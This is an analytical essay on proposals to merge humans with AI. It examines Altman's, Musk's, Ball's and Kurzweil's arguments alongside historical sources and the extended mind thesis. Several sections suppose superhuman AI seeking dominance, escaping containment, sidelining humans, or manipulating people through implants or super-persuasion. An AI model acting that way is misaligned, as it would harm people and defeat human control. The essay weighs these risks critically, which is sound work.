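# Human-AI "merge" and "co-evolution" as proposed futures: the claims and the objections

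## What "merge" and "co-evolution" mean

A human-AI "merge" is any proposed joining of people with artificial intelligence. Some writers use the word for relying on a phone and a chatbot all day, and others for electrodes in the brain or a mind that runs on a computer after the body has died. In his 2017 blog post *The Merge*, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used it for both electrodes and becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". Elon Musk, who founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil also expect humans and machines to join in some form.

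Altman added in the same post that humans and AI are "already in the phase of co-evolution", meaning that each keeps changing the other. Biologists use the term "co-evolution" more strictly.

The vagueness of "merge" matters because evidence for one kind of merge is often not evidence for another. For example, people's dependence on their phones does not show that a mind could run on a computer, and an implant that moves a cursor does not show that humans and AI would have the same goals.

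### Four senses of "merge"

The mildest sense is everyday reliance on devices and software. Altman thought in 2017 that this merge had begun a few years earlier, with phones telling people what to do, social media feeds determining how they felt, and search engines deciding what they thought. This was partly a complaint, since he said he had been addicted to the internet. Strad, a newcomer to AI safety who posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, is more positive, arguing that a person with a laptop, a phone and a chatbot is already noticeably different from a person without them. Strad thinks this difference matters more than whether the person and the technology are physically connected. That seems right as a point about ability, but the test is broad enough to include reading glasses and a library card. Strad also concedes that people with these technologies still feel like normal humans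 using tools, and that it is unclear what merging with AI would mean.

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that links the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or sending signals into it. *The Merge*, a LIFE magazine cover story by the journalist Ashlee Vance, describes the first person to receive Neuralink's BCI. Noland Arbaugh had been paralysed from the neck down since an accident in 2016. On January 28, 2024, a surgeon removed a circular piece of his skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. The electrodes pick up the electrical activity of nearby neurons. A device the size of a quarter sends the signals wirelessly to a computer, and Arbaugh moves the cursor by thinking about where it should go. Vance writes that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain", but this overstates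 what the implant does. By Vance's own description, it transmits Arbaugh's intended movements to a cursor but doesn't bring an AI system's reasoning into his brain.

Mind uploading is the hypothetical copying or transfer of a person's mind into a computer. The roboticist Hans Moravec imagined a robot surgeon removing a conscious patient's brain slice by slice and simulating every neuron in each slice, until the skull was empty and the mind was running on a machine. Replacing parts of the brain with chips, one after another, also counts as uploading, because the resulting mind would depend on little living tissue. In *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, the writer Émile Torres (2026) recounts that Altman told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that uploading was the "full-on-crazy version" of the merge and that he would love it. Torres, a critic of the idea, expects uploaded people to have no bodies,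 never to age, and to share memories so freely that the boundaries between individuals would blur. All of this is speculation about a technology that does not exist. Torres also asks who would own the computers, which is a much less speculative concern because an uploaded person could not exist without one.

In the last sense, a merge is a social union that needs no physical connection and depends on what each side wants and owes the other. Altman argued that two species which both want to be dominant will come into conflict, and that people should therefore want "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". He later raised a difficulty himself in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), a collection of short statements. He worries there about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the right aims, and asks whose values those should be when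 parts of humanity disagree. Another difficulty is whether AIs have any well-being to care about. In the same collection, Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, holds that AIs feel nothing and have no preferences of their own. If he is right, "one team" amounts to people plus well-behaved tools. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, instead expects researchers to regard AI systems as serious candidates for consciousness relatively soon.

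| Sense of "merge" | What joins with what | Can the person go back? | Who would run the machine half? | Does it exist in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday reliance | A person's habits and attention with phones, feeds and chatbots | Yes, though habit and work can make it hard | The companies that provide the services | Yes |
| Brain-computer interface | Brain tissue with electrodes and software | Often, through more surgery, with medical risk and the loss of whatever the device did | The maker of the implant and its software suppliers | Yes, as an aid for some people with paralysis; no, as a joining of human and AI thought |
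| Uploading, or replacement of brain parts | The mind itself with a computer | No, if the procedure destroys the original tissue | Whoever owns the computers | No |
| "One team" | The interests of humans with those of AI systems | Only if people keep the power to withdraw | Unsettled; today AI developers choose the aims they train for | No, it is an aspiration |

### Between tool and successor

Merging lies between two more familiar pictures of the future. In the first, people stay much as they are and use AI as a tool, and in the second, machines replace them. Everyday reliance on AI is close to the first. Uploading is so close to the second that Torres would class uploaded people as a new species.

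Succession seems possible because of superhuman AI, also called superintelligence, which outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes the central argument, which the mathematician I. J. Good made in the 1960s. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Vernor Vinge called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence "the Singularity" because he thought existing ways of predicting the future would fail at that point.

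Altman's 2017 post presented the merge as the alternative to being a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software and then has no further role. Musk long used the same image as a warning. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that in October 2026 he recast it more favorably, saying that humanity's success could involve spreading superintelligence beyond Earth, though he kept his concerns about safety.

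Transhumanism is the view that humans should use technology to overcome their biological limits, including ageing and death. Wright (2026), in *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan*, treats it as a main reason technology executives build machines more capable than people despite the risk. That may be true of some executives, but a transhumanist can want implants or a much longer life and still object to machines replacing humanity.

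### Co-evolution, strict and loose

In biology, co-evolution is change in the inherited traits of two interacting species, where each species' traits select for changes in the other's. The biologist Jeremy Yoder, in *Don't ask "when is it coevolution?" — ask "how?"* (2025), traces the strict definition to a 1980 article by Daniel Janzen. Under Janzen's definition, a trait in one population evolves in response to a trait in a second population, and the second population then evolves in response to that change. Later biologists added that the two populations should adapt at the same time.

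Researchers have rarely shown that wild species meet this demanding standard, which requires measuring natural selection on both sides and tracing it to the interaction. Even in the seemingly clear case of milkweeds, which make toxins that deter insects, and monarch butterflies, which detoxify and store those toxins, Yoder notes that researchers measured selection on the plant's toxins in 2005 and on the butterfly's defences only in 2021. Researchers have had more success in the laboratory, for instance with bacteria and the viruses that infect them. Yoder would relax the definition and have biologists ask how species evolve together, including through processes that are slow, happen one step at a time or involve many species. Even this broader definition concerns how species shape each other's genetic diversity.

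Co-evolution can occur even when people design one side. When plant breeders develop a crop that resists a disease, the disease organism evolves to overcome the resistance, and the breeders produce another variety. People choose the crop's changes, but both the crop and the disease organism pass their traits on to offspring.

Altman uses "co-evolution" more loosely. In his account, AI affects people, people improve the AI, and the AI helps design better chips, on which people run more AI. This mutual influence can be real and important without any change in human genes. People in this loop pass on habits, skills and institutions, which spread by learning and can change within a few years. Altman's sense is therefore much easier to satisfy than the biological one, which requires that selection on inherited traits drive the change on both sides.

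### Where the ideas come from

*Darwin Among the Machines*, Samuel Butler's 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, applied evolution to machinery less than four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. Butler proposed, with a good deal of mockery, that machines were a new kingdom of life. People kept and improved the useful ones, and this played the role that natural selection plays for plants and animals. "We are ourselves creating our own successors," he wrote, and he expected people to become the machines' domestic animals, kindly treated and probably better off. Machines would need people to build and repair them, so each side would depend on the other, at least until machines could reproduce by themselves. Butler's remedy was to destroy every machine at once, and he added that if this was impossible, humanity's servitude had already begun.

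Two years later he took the other side. In *Lucubratio Ebria* (1865), published in The Press, he corrected "a previous correspondent", who was himself, for treating machines as separate beings. He now argued that they are extra limbs of the human body. An umbrella is an organ, a pocket-book holds part of a man's memory, and a train is a foot that five hundred people can own together. Butler supposed that carrying a stick for millions of years had taught the human race to walk upright, so that a tool had reshaped the body. He observed that the rich could attach far more limbs than the poor, and joked that wealth now divided humanity into its main varieties. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), rival authors argue for the two views. Critical Posthumanism, an online reference work, finds an early idea of co-evolution there, in the claim that machines "make him man" as much as man has made them.

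In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) wanted something closer to a partnership than Butler's extra limbs, which obey their owner. He opened with the example of a fig tree that cannot reproduce without the wasp that pollinates it, while the wasp's larva lives and feeds inside the tree's ovary. Biologists still regard such pairs as among the most intimate cases of co-evolution between plants and pollinators. *Genomes of Wiebesia Fig Wasps Reveal the Adaptation and Codiversification* (2026) compared wasps that pollinate two varieties of one fig species and found duplicated smell-receptor genes that may help the wasps adapt to the scent of their hosts.

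In Licklider's proposed partnership, people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work in between. His evidence was a record of his own working hours in 1957, which showed that he spent about 85 percent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. In one case he spent several hours putting data from six experiments into comparable form, and then needed only a few seconds to see the answer. He admitted that a sample of one was inadequate.

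Licklider distinguished this partnership from a "mechanically extended man", who supplies all the direction while the machine helps. He also denied that a system was symbiotic if its human operators were there to help the machine, mostly by doing the jobs that engineers had failed to automate. The distinction is still useful, because a person can be closely tied to a machine and have little say in what they do together.

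Licklider's comparison with the fig and wasp does not fit the long-term future he expected. The fig and wasp stay together because each needs the other, but Licklider thought machines would one day outdo the human brain at most of what it does, and he was willing to concede "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone". An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would do little militarily significant thinking alone before 1980. By Licklider's reckoning, that left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he allowed that the fifteen might be ten or 500. He expected people to set the goals "at least in the early years".

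In *Human Culture*, a paper for a workshop on artificial life at Los Alamos, Moravec (1987) described what comes after such an interim as a "genetic takeover". He set out the steps in his book *Mind Children* (1988). Humans already store much of what they know outside their genes, in brains, libraries and computers. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture can pass from one generation of machines to the next, and Moravec wrote that human DNA is then "out of a job". This would end the dependence that Butler had counted on to keep the machines kind. Moravec was untroubled by this and, in words that Wright quotes, hoped people would take pride in machines that called themselves "our descendants". He also thought human minds could move into machines, so he is a source for both uploading and succession, which his work does not sharply separate.

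Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, looked for a route to superhuman intelligence that would not leave people behind. He told a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993 that such intelligence might come from computers alone, from large networks together with their users, from biology, or from interfaces so intimate that the user would count as superhumanly intelligent. He called the work on networks and interfaces Intelligence Amplification and thought it was already happening, mostly unnoticed. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He also thought this route was probably easier than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a mind. So far, however, AI systems have advanced much faster than any device for amplifying a healthy person's brain.

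Vinge's best hope was that humans "would become their own successors" and remember their roots, but he had doubts. A reviewer had warned him that amplifying individuals' intelligence would create "a rather sinister elite", and Vinge suspected that a mind built from scratch might be gentler than one shaped by millions of years of deadly competition. A mind that lived indefinitely would also have to keep growing, and he wondered how much sympathy it could have for the person it had once been. He had hoped that amplification would prove clearly safer than AI alone, but concluded only that it might give people more options.

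## Merging as a way to survive superhuman AI

Vinge ended up treating amplified human intelligence as one more option. Altman and Musk have gone further, arguing that merging may be people's best chance of surviving superhuman AI. They reason that nobody can expect to stay safe for long beside something far more intelligent with aims of its own, so people should become part of it.

### Altman's argument, step by step

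Altman made the case in a few paragraphs in 2017 and left some of the steps unstated. With the gaps filled in, it goes roughly as follows:

1. Unless people destroy themselves first, someone will build AI that is smarter than any human.
2. Two species will come into conflict if both want something that only one can have.
3. Humans and superhuman AI will be two such species, because each will want to be the dominant one.
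4. People could not count on winning that conflict.
5. A merge would turn the two sides into one team whose members care about each other's well-being, which would remove the cause of the conflict.
6. A merge is therefore "probably our best-case scenario". The alternative is that humanity serves as the biological bootloader and then fades "into an evolutionary tree branch".

Altman takes for granted that AI will want dominance and only implies that people might lose to it. His conclusion, which he hedges with "probably" and "my guess", depends on both claims.

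The claim that superhuman AI is coming looks much better supported now than it did in 2017. Altman based it on exponential growth in computing power and in the number of AI researchers, and argued that only arrogance makes people assume they will never build anything smarter than themselves. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, reports that in October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical papers by an unreleased model. The papers addressed more than 370 open problems.

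The argument for merging is strongest when merging is compared with trying to control a smarter AI. Altman told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that any future without a merge would bring conflict, and that "we enslave the AI or it enslaves us", as Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* quotes him. If he is right, people who didn't merge would have to contain a more intelligent opponent forever, and a single escape might be enough for them to lose. If the AI had interests of its own, containing it would also mean holding a thinking being captive. A merge would remove the need to win this conflict. Rival royal houses used to intermarry for much the same reason, though the marriages did not always prevent war.

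### Musk: merge or become a pet

Musk gave a fuller account in 2017, in interviews for Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*. He said people would either merge with AI or end up useless or "like a pet", such as a house cat, and added that a house cat was a good outcome. He had used the same image at a technology conference in 2016. According to BioEdge's *Unless we act quickly, humans will be house pets to robots*, he also called for a "neural lace" in the brain at that conference and said he would probably have to make one if nobody else did.

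Musk argued that people communicate with machines too slowly. An AI that had to wait for someone typing with two thumbs would go ahead by itself. The more separate it stayed, the more likely it would be to turn on people, since nothing would guarantee that its goals matched theirs. With a fast enough link, Musk thought, the AI would become a third layer of the mind, on top of the limbic system (older brain structures involved in hunger, fear and desire) and the cortex, which does most of the reasoning. Its answers would feel like the person's own ideas. In *Elon Musk Invented Neuralink Because He’s Worried About a Terminator-Style Attack*, Shen (2017) reported a post from the same month in which Musk said Neuralink's purpose was to "avoid AI becoming other".

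Musk also worried that a small group of people would monopolise AI. In a 2018 television interview summarised in Axios' *Elon Musk*, he said he wanted a "democratization of intelligence" so that governments and large corporations would not hold it all in digital form. He imagined billions of people, each with an AI extension, deciding the future together. So the merge he proposes has to prevent AI from acting against people and also stop a few people from using it against everyone else.

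### Ball: keeping a grasp on the world

Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that AI will fight anyone. In *Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay published in Hyperdimensional in early 2024, he expects everyone to have a personal AI assistant with expertise in every technical field. Soon afterwards, each person would have the equivalent of a company of ten people, then a hundred, then a thousand. These systems would also deal with one another in ways that people might not understand in detail. Even if every AI did what its owner asked, the world could become too fast and complicated for people to follow.

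Ball dislikes the alternative of limiting AI, because a hard limit would commit governments to policing software by force anywhere in the world, unless they put all AI data centres under a global institution or destroyed them. He therefore expects that people will need "the accelerated fusion of man and machine", among other breakthroughs, to maintain their collective grasp on the world. He cites writing as a precedent that expanded the mind's abilities without surgery, since long chains of reasoning must have been very hard to construct before people could see their thoughts on a page. Ball focuses on devices that stay outside the skull, such as earbuds that might one day read the brain's electrical signals, and he allows that a better user interface might be enough.

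This is the most defensible version of the survival argument, partly because Ball promises less. He writes that "we have no idea" whether such technologies will let people keep pace with AI, but that humans may well lose their primacy if they don't try. He also thinks people who merge would probably outcompete those who don't, "perhaps comically so", and doubts that markets would protect anyone who opted out. Although he is deeply sceptical of regulation, he concludes that governments will eventually have to intervene on their behalf. By his account, merging could leave some people in the position Musk fears for everyone, outclassed by much faster minds.

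### How the statements changed

On August 3, 2014, Musk wrote, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and added that this was "increasingly probable". Arena's *The Silicon Man* reproduces that post beside one of April 2, 2025, in which he wrote that "it increasingly appears that humanity is a biological bootloader". Between the two posts, he tried several responses. In 2015 he told Wait But Why that people shouldn't build superintelligent AI. In 2017 he told the site that his warnings had clearly had no effect, so he would have to help develop such AI well. By 2018 he was saying that humans must merge with machines. Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* (2019) quotes him describing Neuralink's ultimate purpose as securing "humanity's future as a civilization relative to AI".

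Musk's attitude to people serving as a bootloader for AI has changed more than his forecast. The Arena essay treats his 2025 post as the moment when he gave up, but he had already called this outcome increasingly probable in 2014. By 2025 he had dropped the word "hope", and in the October 2026 remark reported by IBTimes UK, he described the bootloader's role as a possible form of success. If so, merging is much less urgent, because the fate it would prevent may be acceptable. Musk has at times combined the bootloader idea with support for merging. In quotations on an undated page at organism.earth, he calls people "the biological bootloader for AI" and describes merging with AI as the best case.

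Altman's early statements were his most extreme. In 2016 he said he would love to upload his brain. Torres recounts that he also told *The New Yorker* that humanity's descendants would either "conquer the galaxy or extinguish consciousness in the universe forever". According to Truthdig, he signed up in 2018 with Nectome, a startup, to have his brain digitised when he dies. His 2017 essay, which discussed electrodes and chatbot friends, was milder, but it still presented a merge or a slow fade as the only options. In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, he treated the merge as something a person could choose or decline. He expected many people to go on living in much the same way and "at least some" to "plug in", and he wrote that the merge "happens slowly".

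On May 1, 2026, Altman posted that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not "entities to replace them". The post was about employment, as Neowin's *Sam Altman says OpenAI doesn't want to replace you with AI* shows, and Altman went on to say that "jobs doomerism" was probably wrong in the long term. Torres presents the post as contradicting Altman's earlier remarks, but it doesn't show that Altman has given up on merging, or even that he had merging in mind. In another *New Yorker* article that year, which Truthdig quotes, he said that winning would mean "people crazy uplevel".

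In *Built for broad benefit*, a plan OpenAI published on June 8, 2026, Altman and Pachocki (2026) want powerful AI to remain "subject to human control", with people deciding what is worth doing. They write that automating everything would be dangerous and unfulfilling. The plan does not mention merging. It describes humans in charge of a separate and more capable AI. In 2016, Altman expected this sort of arrangement to end with one side enslaving the other. Altman and Pachocki give no sign that they see human control as a stage on the way to a slow merge, which would reconcile the two positions.

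### Would an AI want dominance?

Here, an AI "wants" dominance if it reliably acts to gain and keep control, whether or not it feels anything. Altman's loose comparison with rival species makes such behavior seem natural. Humans compete for status and territory at least partly because ancestors who did so left more descendants. AI systems have no such ancestry. Developers train them, and a system trained to be useful might have no tendency to seize control, however capable it became.

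Defenders of the argument can fairly reply that dominance need not be the AI's goal. Almost any ambitious project is easier with more resources and nobody able to interfere, so an AI could push people aside while pursuing another goal. Arena's essayist compares this to people who level ant colonies to build houses but bear the ants no ill will. Musk made a similar point to Axios in 2018, saying that when humans became much smarter than other primates, they pushed the rest into small habitats, and that few gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees remain. This version of the premise is probably right for an AI with large goals and no concern for people.

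But it weakens the case for merging in particular. If the danger comes from indifference, people need an AI that cares what happens to them, whether or not anyone has merged with it. Gorillas would have done better if humans had valued them and their forests more. Connecting a gorilla's brain to a human's would have helped only if it had changed what the human wanted.

### Would joining an AI give it good aims?

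Altman hopes a merge would produce a team whose members all care about each other, but he does not explain how joining would bring this about. An AI that already cares about people is not much of a threat even if it stays separate. If it doesn't care about them, a merge would give it direct access to their brains, or at least help it gain their trust. The Wait But Why article, though enthusiastic about implants, warns that a clever hacker could use one to change someone's thoughts or vote without their knowing, and a hostile superhuman AI would presumably be able to do the same.

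One reply is that the link itself supplies the AI's aims. Musk told Wait But Why that if AI is tied to the wills of many people, it will bring about what many people want. Ball suggests how this might work. Much of what people know is tacit, or hard to put into words, and an AI with enough access to brain data might be able to state a user's desires better than the user could. That would help, because an AI can do harm by misunderstanding what people want. But an AI could understand a person's wishes without serving them, just as con artists use what they know about their victims to exploit them.

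Musk's analogy with the brain is a better defence. He thought a tightly linked AI would relate to the cortex as the cortex relates to the limbic system. The cortex is far more intelligent than the limbic system, yet it spends much of its time meeting the limbic system's needs for food, comfort and entertainment. So in at least one long-standing case, the more intelligent partner works for the less intelligent one, and neither seems foreign to the other.

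I doubt the precedent would carry over, and the same article contains a reason for doubt.

 

The technologist Ramez Naam looks forward to implants that would weaken sugar cravings on a schedule. The cortex would then be using technology to overrule the limbic system, and by the same analogy an AI layer might one day weaken its user's inconvenient wishes. The cortex and the limbic system also share one body and die together, whereas an AI in a data centre would outlive its user.

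Musk's remaining argument is that if billions of people had AI extensions, no single person or AI could easily overpower the rest. He said it would be fine if everyone came from Superman's home planet, but a single Superman with Hitler's personality would be a problem. This would probably work better against a human monopolist than against badly designed AI. The extensions might run on copies of a few companies' models and share the same faults, and they would restrain each other only if most acted in their users' interests. The argument also assumes that defence is about as easy as attack, yet Musk himself warned in the 2018 interview that a swarm of assassin drones would cost very little.

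### What a friendship or an implant would protect against

Altman mentions electrodes and close friendship with a chatbot in the same sentence, as if either would be enough. Friendship could help only by changing how the two sides treat each other, since it would not make anyone faster or more powerful. An AI might come to give weight to the welfare of the people it dealt with, and people might be slower to provoke a conflict. Friendship is also cheap and requires no surgery, so billions of people could have it. But the protection would depend entirely on the AI's goodwill, and the friendship would give the AI influence over the person.

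Musk seems alert to this risk. EconoTimes' *Elon Musk Says Many Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super Intelligences* (2026) reports a post of October 19 in which he warned about "super persuasive super intelligences" and said he might succumb himself. Someone who regards a chatbot as a close friend would presumably be easier for it to persuade. Truthdig's essayist denies that befriending a chatbot is a merge. That seems right for the survival argument, because friends remain separate and can fall out.

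An implant would add to what a person can do. Ball worries about AI systems that are obedient but too fast for people to follow. In that situation, a good enough implant might let people stay involved in decisions they would otherwise miss. It would be much less useful against a hostile AI, and it would add a new point of attack. Friendship helps most when the AI is already friendly, and an implant helps most when the AI already does what people ask, so both would help least in the case Altman's conflict premise describes, where a superhuman AI competes with people for control.

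Uploading would go further and remove the biological side. Truthdig's essayist objects that uploaded people would be a different species, so escaping extinction this way would itself make humanity extinct. A defender can answer that people mostly want to save themselves and those they love, and care less about a biological category. That answer works only if an uploaded mind would still be the same person. The essayist also claims Altman predicts that AI will enslave everyone who refuses to merge, which overstates what Altman said. In 2016 he allowed that either humans or AI might enslave the other, and in 2025 he expected many people to carry on much as before.

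### Would the link be ready in time?

A brain implant can guard against superhuman AI only if people have it before the AI gets too far ahead. Musk recognised this in 2017, when he said the pace of progress on interfaces "matters a lot". He had not gone into genetics for the same reason, since a genetically enhanced child would still take twenty years to grow up. He thought people without disabilities would be able to use an interface in about eight to ten years (2025 to 2027), depending heavily on regulators. 2025 has passed, and implants remain medical devices.

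Others were more cautious from the start. Naam told Wait But Why that it might take 50 years before people began getting interfaces for reasons other than disability, though he hoped to be wrong. Kenneth Shepard, who researches brain interfaces at Columbia University, told Axios in 2019 that American regulators approve an implant only if its benefits far outweigh its risks, and that any surgery carries a lot of risk. To justify the operation, a healthy person would have to gain something comparable to what a person with paralysis could gain.

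Some forecasts put highly capable AI before the merge. Altman predicted in March 2026 that the cognitive capacity inside data centres could exceed human capacity outside them by late 2028, according to Fortune (2026). Both he and Musk have said this year that the singularity has begun. Kurzweil forecasts human-level AI in about 2029 and the merge in about 2045 (Fortune, 2026). In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman suggested that "true high-bandwidth brain-computer interfaces" might be among the discoveries of the decade to 2035, when he expected AI to be speeding up science enormously. On that timetable, people would need very capable AI to invent the interfaces meant to protect them from it.

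Defenders can reply that a gradual merge has no single deadline. Altman believed in 2017 that it was already under way, Ball writes that humanity is "already midair", and Musk counts phones and watches as an early version of the extra layer. On this view, today's assistants would help people cope with today's AI, better assistants and wearable sensors would help with the next generation, and implants would come last. When the Wait But Why interviewer doubted that an interface would be enough, since computers process information so much faster than people, Musk conceded that it would not solve every problem but called it "directionally correct". This reply has some merit because nobody needs protection from a superhuman AI that doesn't exist yet, and AI that is good at medicine and engineering could speed up work on implants.

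But the reply succeeds only if each stage leaves people better able to hold their own against that stage's AI, and growing reliance on AI could leave them less able. In the same March 2026 remarks, Altman predicted that chief executives, presidents and top scientists would become entirely unable to do their jobs without relying heavily on AI. They would be closer to AI than any leaders before them but less able to overrule it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, complains that Altman's essay tries to persuade readers that everything will be fine when by default it won't be. A slow change gives people more chances to correct mistakes, but only if they remain able to correct them.

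The surest way to have the link ready in time would be to slow AI development. Altman called for worldwide coordination in his 2017 essay, and Altman and Pachocki want an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when necessary. But a slowdown would also give researchers more time to make AI safe in other ways, so people would have less need to merge to survive.

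## Merging as an extension of the self

Ray Kurzweil argues that merging with AI would continue a human habit of making tools part of ourselves, which he says in WNYC Studios' *The Future Brain* has gone on since "we picked up a stick to reach a higher branch". His case does not depend on AI being dangerous. Butler's 1865 letter also used the example of a stick and made much the same argument, but Butler was at least half joking, while Kurzweil means it literally and has given dates for the merger.

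### Kurzweil's account

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs, each of which grows out of the way the previous one processed information. The first was physics and chemistry, the second was life with its DNA, and the third was animals with brains. Humans began the fourth by building technology that stores information outside the head, from papyrus to hard drives. In the fifth, people will merge their own thinking with digital technology, and in the sixth their intelligence will spread through the universe and turn ordinary matter into computers. Kurzweil places humanity in the fourth epoch for now and expects the fifth to begin when an AI passes a demanding version of the Turing test, in which a machine must hold a written conversation that nobody can tell from a human's. Since 1999, he has predicted that this will happen in 2029.

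The merge would take place in the neocortex, the main part of the cortex. Kurzweil expects that during the 2030s people will connect its upper levels to computers in the cloud, which would then work as extra layers of "virtual neurons". In Fortune's *Can we reverse engineer the brain* (2013), he described the connecting devices as computers the size of blood cells that would reach the brain through the bloodstream. He compares this expansion with the growth of the brain during human evolution, which added roughly a cubic inch every 100,000 years, while by his figures the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every sixteen months.

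He writes that the nonbiological part of a mind will have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part by the time the link works, and that people will have extended their minds many millions of times over by 2045. The two figures are consistent, since a thousandfold increase takes ten doublings, or a little over thirteen years. But they are based on a trend in the price of computation. That trend doesn't show that a brain could use so much computing power, or that a million times more of it would make anyone a million times more intelligent.

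Kurzweil still stood by the dates in September 2026, according to itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026). That month he told an audience at Subsense, a brain-interface company he now advises, that the ultimate aim was to merge the smartphone with the brain. Oreskovic's *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (2026) reports that he regards a phone in the hand as a barrier that slows people's access to AI.

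Kurzweil also thinks the merge removes the rivalry between humans and AI that worries Altman and Musk, writing that AI will be an extension of people instead of their competitor. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* quotes him as saying that AIs "will become part of us", so that whatever they achieve, "it is we who will be doing those things". In remarks that Fortune printed in November 2026, he said that AI did not come from Mars, that people created it, and that creating it is a way of "expanding who we are".

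Kurzweil is too quick to infer that something is part of us because we made it. People also made the stock market and the hydrogen bomb, and neither is part of anyone's mind. He needs an account of when a thing outside the body becomes part of a person. "The Extended Mind," by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, gives the best-known one, using a notebook as an example.

### Otto's notebook

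The extended mind is the thesis that notebooks, phones or software can be parts of a person's mind when they play the right role in thinking. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, introduce it with the computer game Tetris, in which players rotate falling shapes to fit them into gaps. Imagining a quarter turn takes about a second. Pressing a button to make the turn on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button, and players often press it to find out whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with an implant that rotates the shape inside the head as fast as the computer does. Most people would call that thinking. Clark and Chalmers ask why using the button should not count as thinking too, when the only difference is that the rotation happens outside the skull.

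Clark and Chalmers argue that a process that would count as thinking inside the head counts as thinking wherever it happens, and they extend this argument to beliefs. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address, and walks there too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides what he does just as Inga's memory guides her. On their view, a twin of Otto's with an identical brain, who had written down 51st Street by mistake, would hold a different belief and walk to a different place.

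A guidebook that someone consults once doesn't qualify. Clark and Chalmers pick out four features of Otto's case:

1. The notebook is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He automatically accepts what he finds there.
4. He consciously accepted the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

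Clark and Chalmers regard the first three as crucial but are less sure about the fourth, since people may pick up beliefs without noticing. They also conclude that Otto is partly made up of his notebook, so interfering with it may be morally like interfering with him. According to a footnote, they are listed in order of how strongly they believe the central thesis, with Clark first.

Not every philosopher of mind accepts the extended mind thesis. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* contrasts it with the rival "embedded" view, on which tools shape and support a person's thinking but stay outside the mind. An embedded theorist can agree that Otto would be lost without his notebook and still deny that the addresses written in it are among his beliefs. The two sides seldom disagree about what Otto will do next, but they disagree more sharply about what someone does to him by taking the notebook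 away.

### A chatbot in place of the notebook

If Otto switched to a chatbot, some of what it stored would be notebook entries in another form, such as an address he had told it the week before or his sister's birthday. These can meet all four conditions. It is less clear whether the answers it composes for him can.

A heavy user could easily meet the first condition. The second fails when the service is down or Otto stops paying, but Clark and Chalmers allow short interruptions, since Inga loses access to her memory when she sleeps. The third requires the user to accept the chatbot's answers automatically, which a careful user won't do because chatbots make mistakes. By this test, a chatbot most readily becomes part of a person's mind when the person carelessly accepts its answers without checking them. A newly composed answer fails the fourth condition, because Otto cannot have accepted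 it before it was written.

Noller (2025), in *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, regards large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as a qualitatively new stage in the history of AI. These models are also hard to fit into a theory built around storage, because they can suggest how to finish a thought, which Otto's notebook could not do. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, propose the term "midtended" for work that falls between creation a person steers from within and processes that extend beyond the body. An example would be a writer who types half a sentence and accepts the software's suggested ending. The writer may not have intended that ending beforehand, but may come to mean it on reading it.

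Torres is hostile to merging but describes heavy AI use in terms that Clark and Chalmers could accept. Torres writes that students who hand their critical thinking to chatbots are building AI into their cognitive systems alongside parts of the brain such as the hippocampus. If AI suddenly became unavailable, Torres adds, they might experience the loss as serious but reversible brain damage. Clark and Chalmers likewise say that removing the external part of such a system lowers a person's competence, as removing part of the brain would. Their thesis can therefore support a warning about dependence as easily as it can support enthusiasm for merging.

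Suppose the chatbot's maker changes the underlying model while Otto is asleep. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe what was written in his notebook if somebody had tampered with it. They decline to give a general answer, but their conditions suggest one. If a stranger changed 53rd Street to 51st, Otto would wake with the same brain, open the notebook, trust it and walk to the wrong street. The first three conditions would hold, and only the doubtful fourth would give him grounds to say that the new belief wasn't his.

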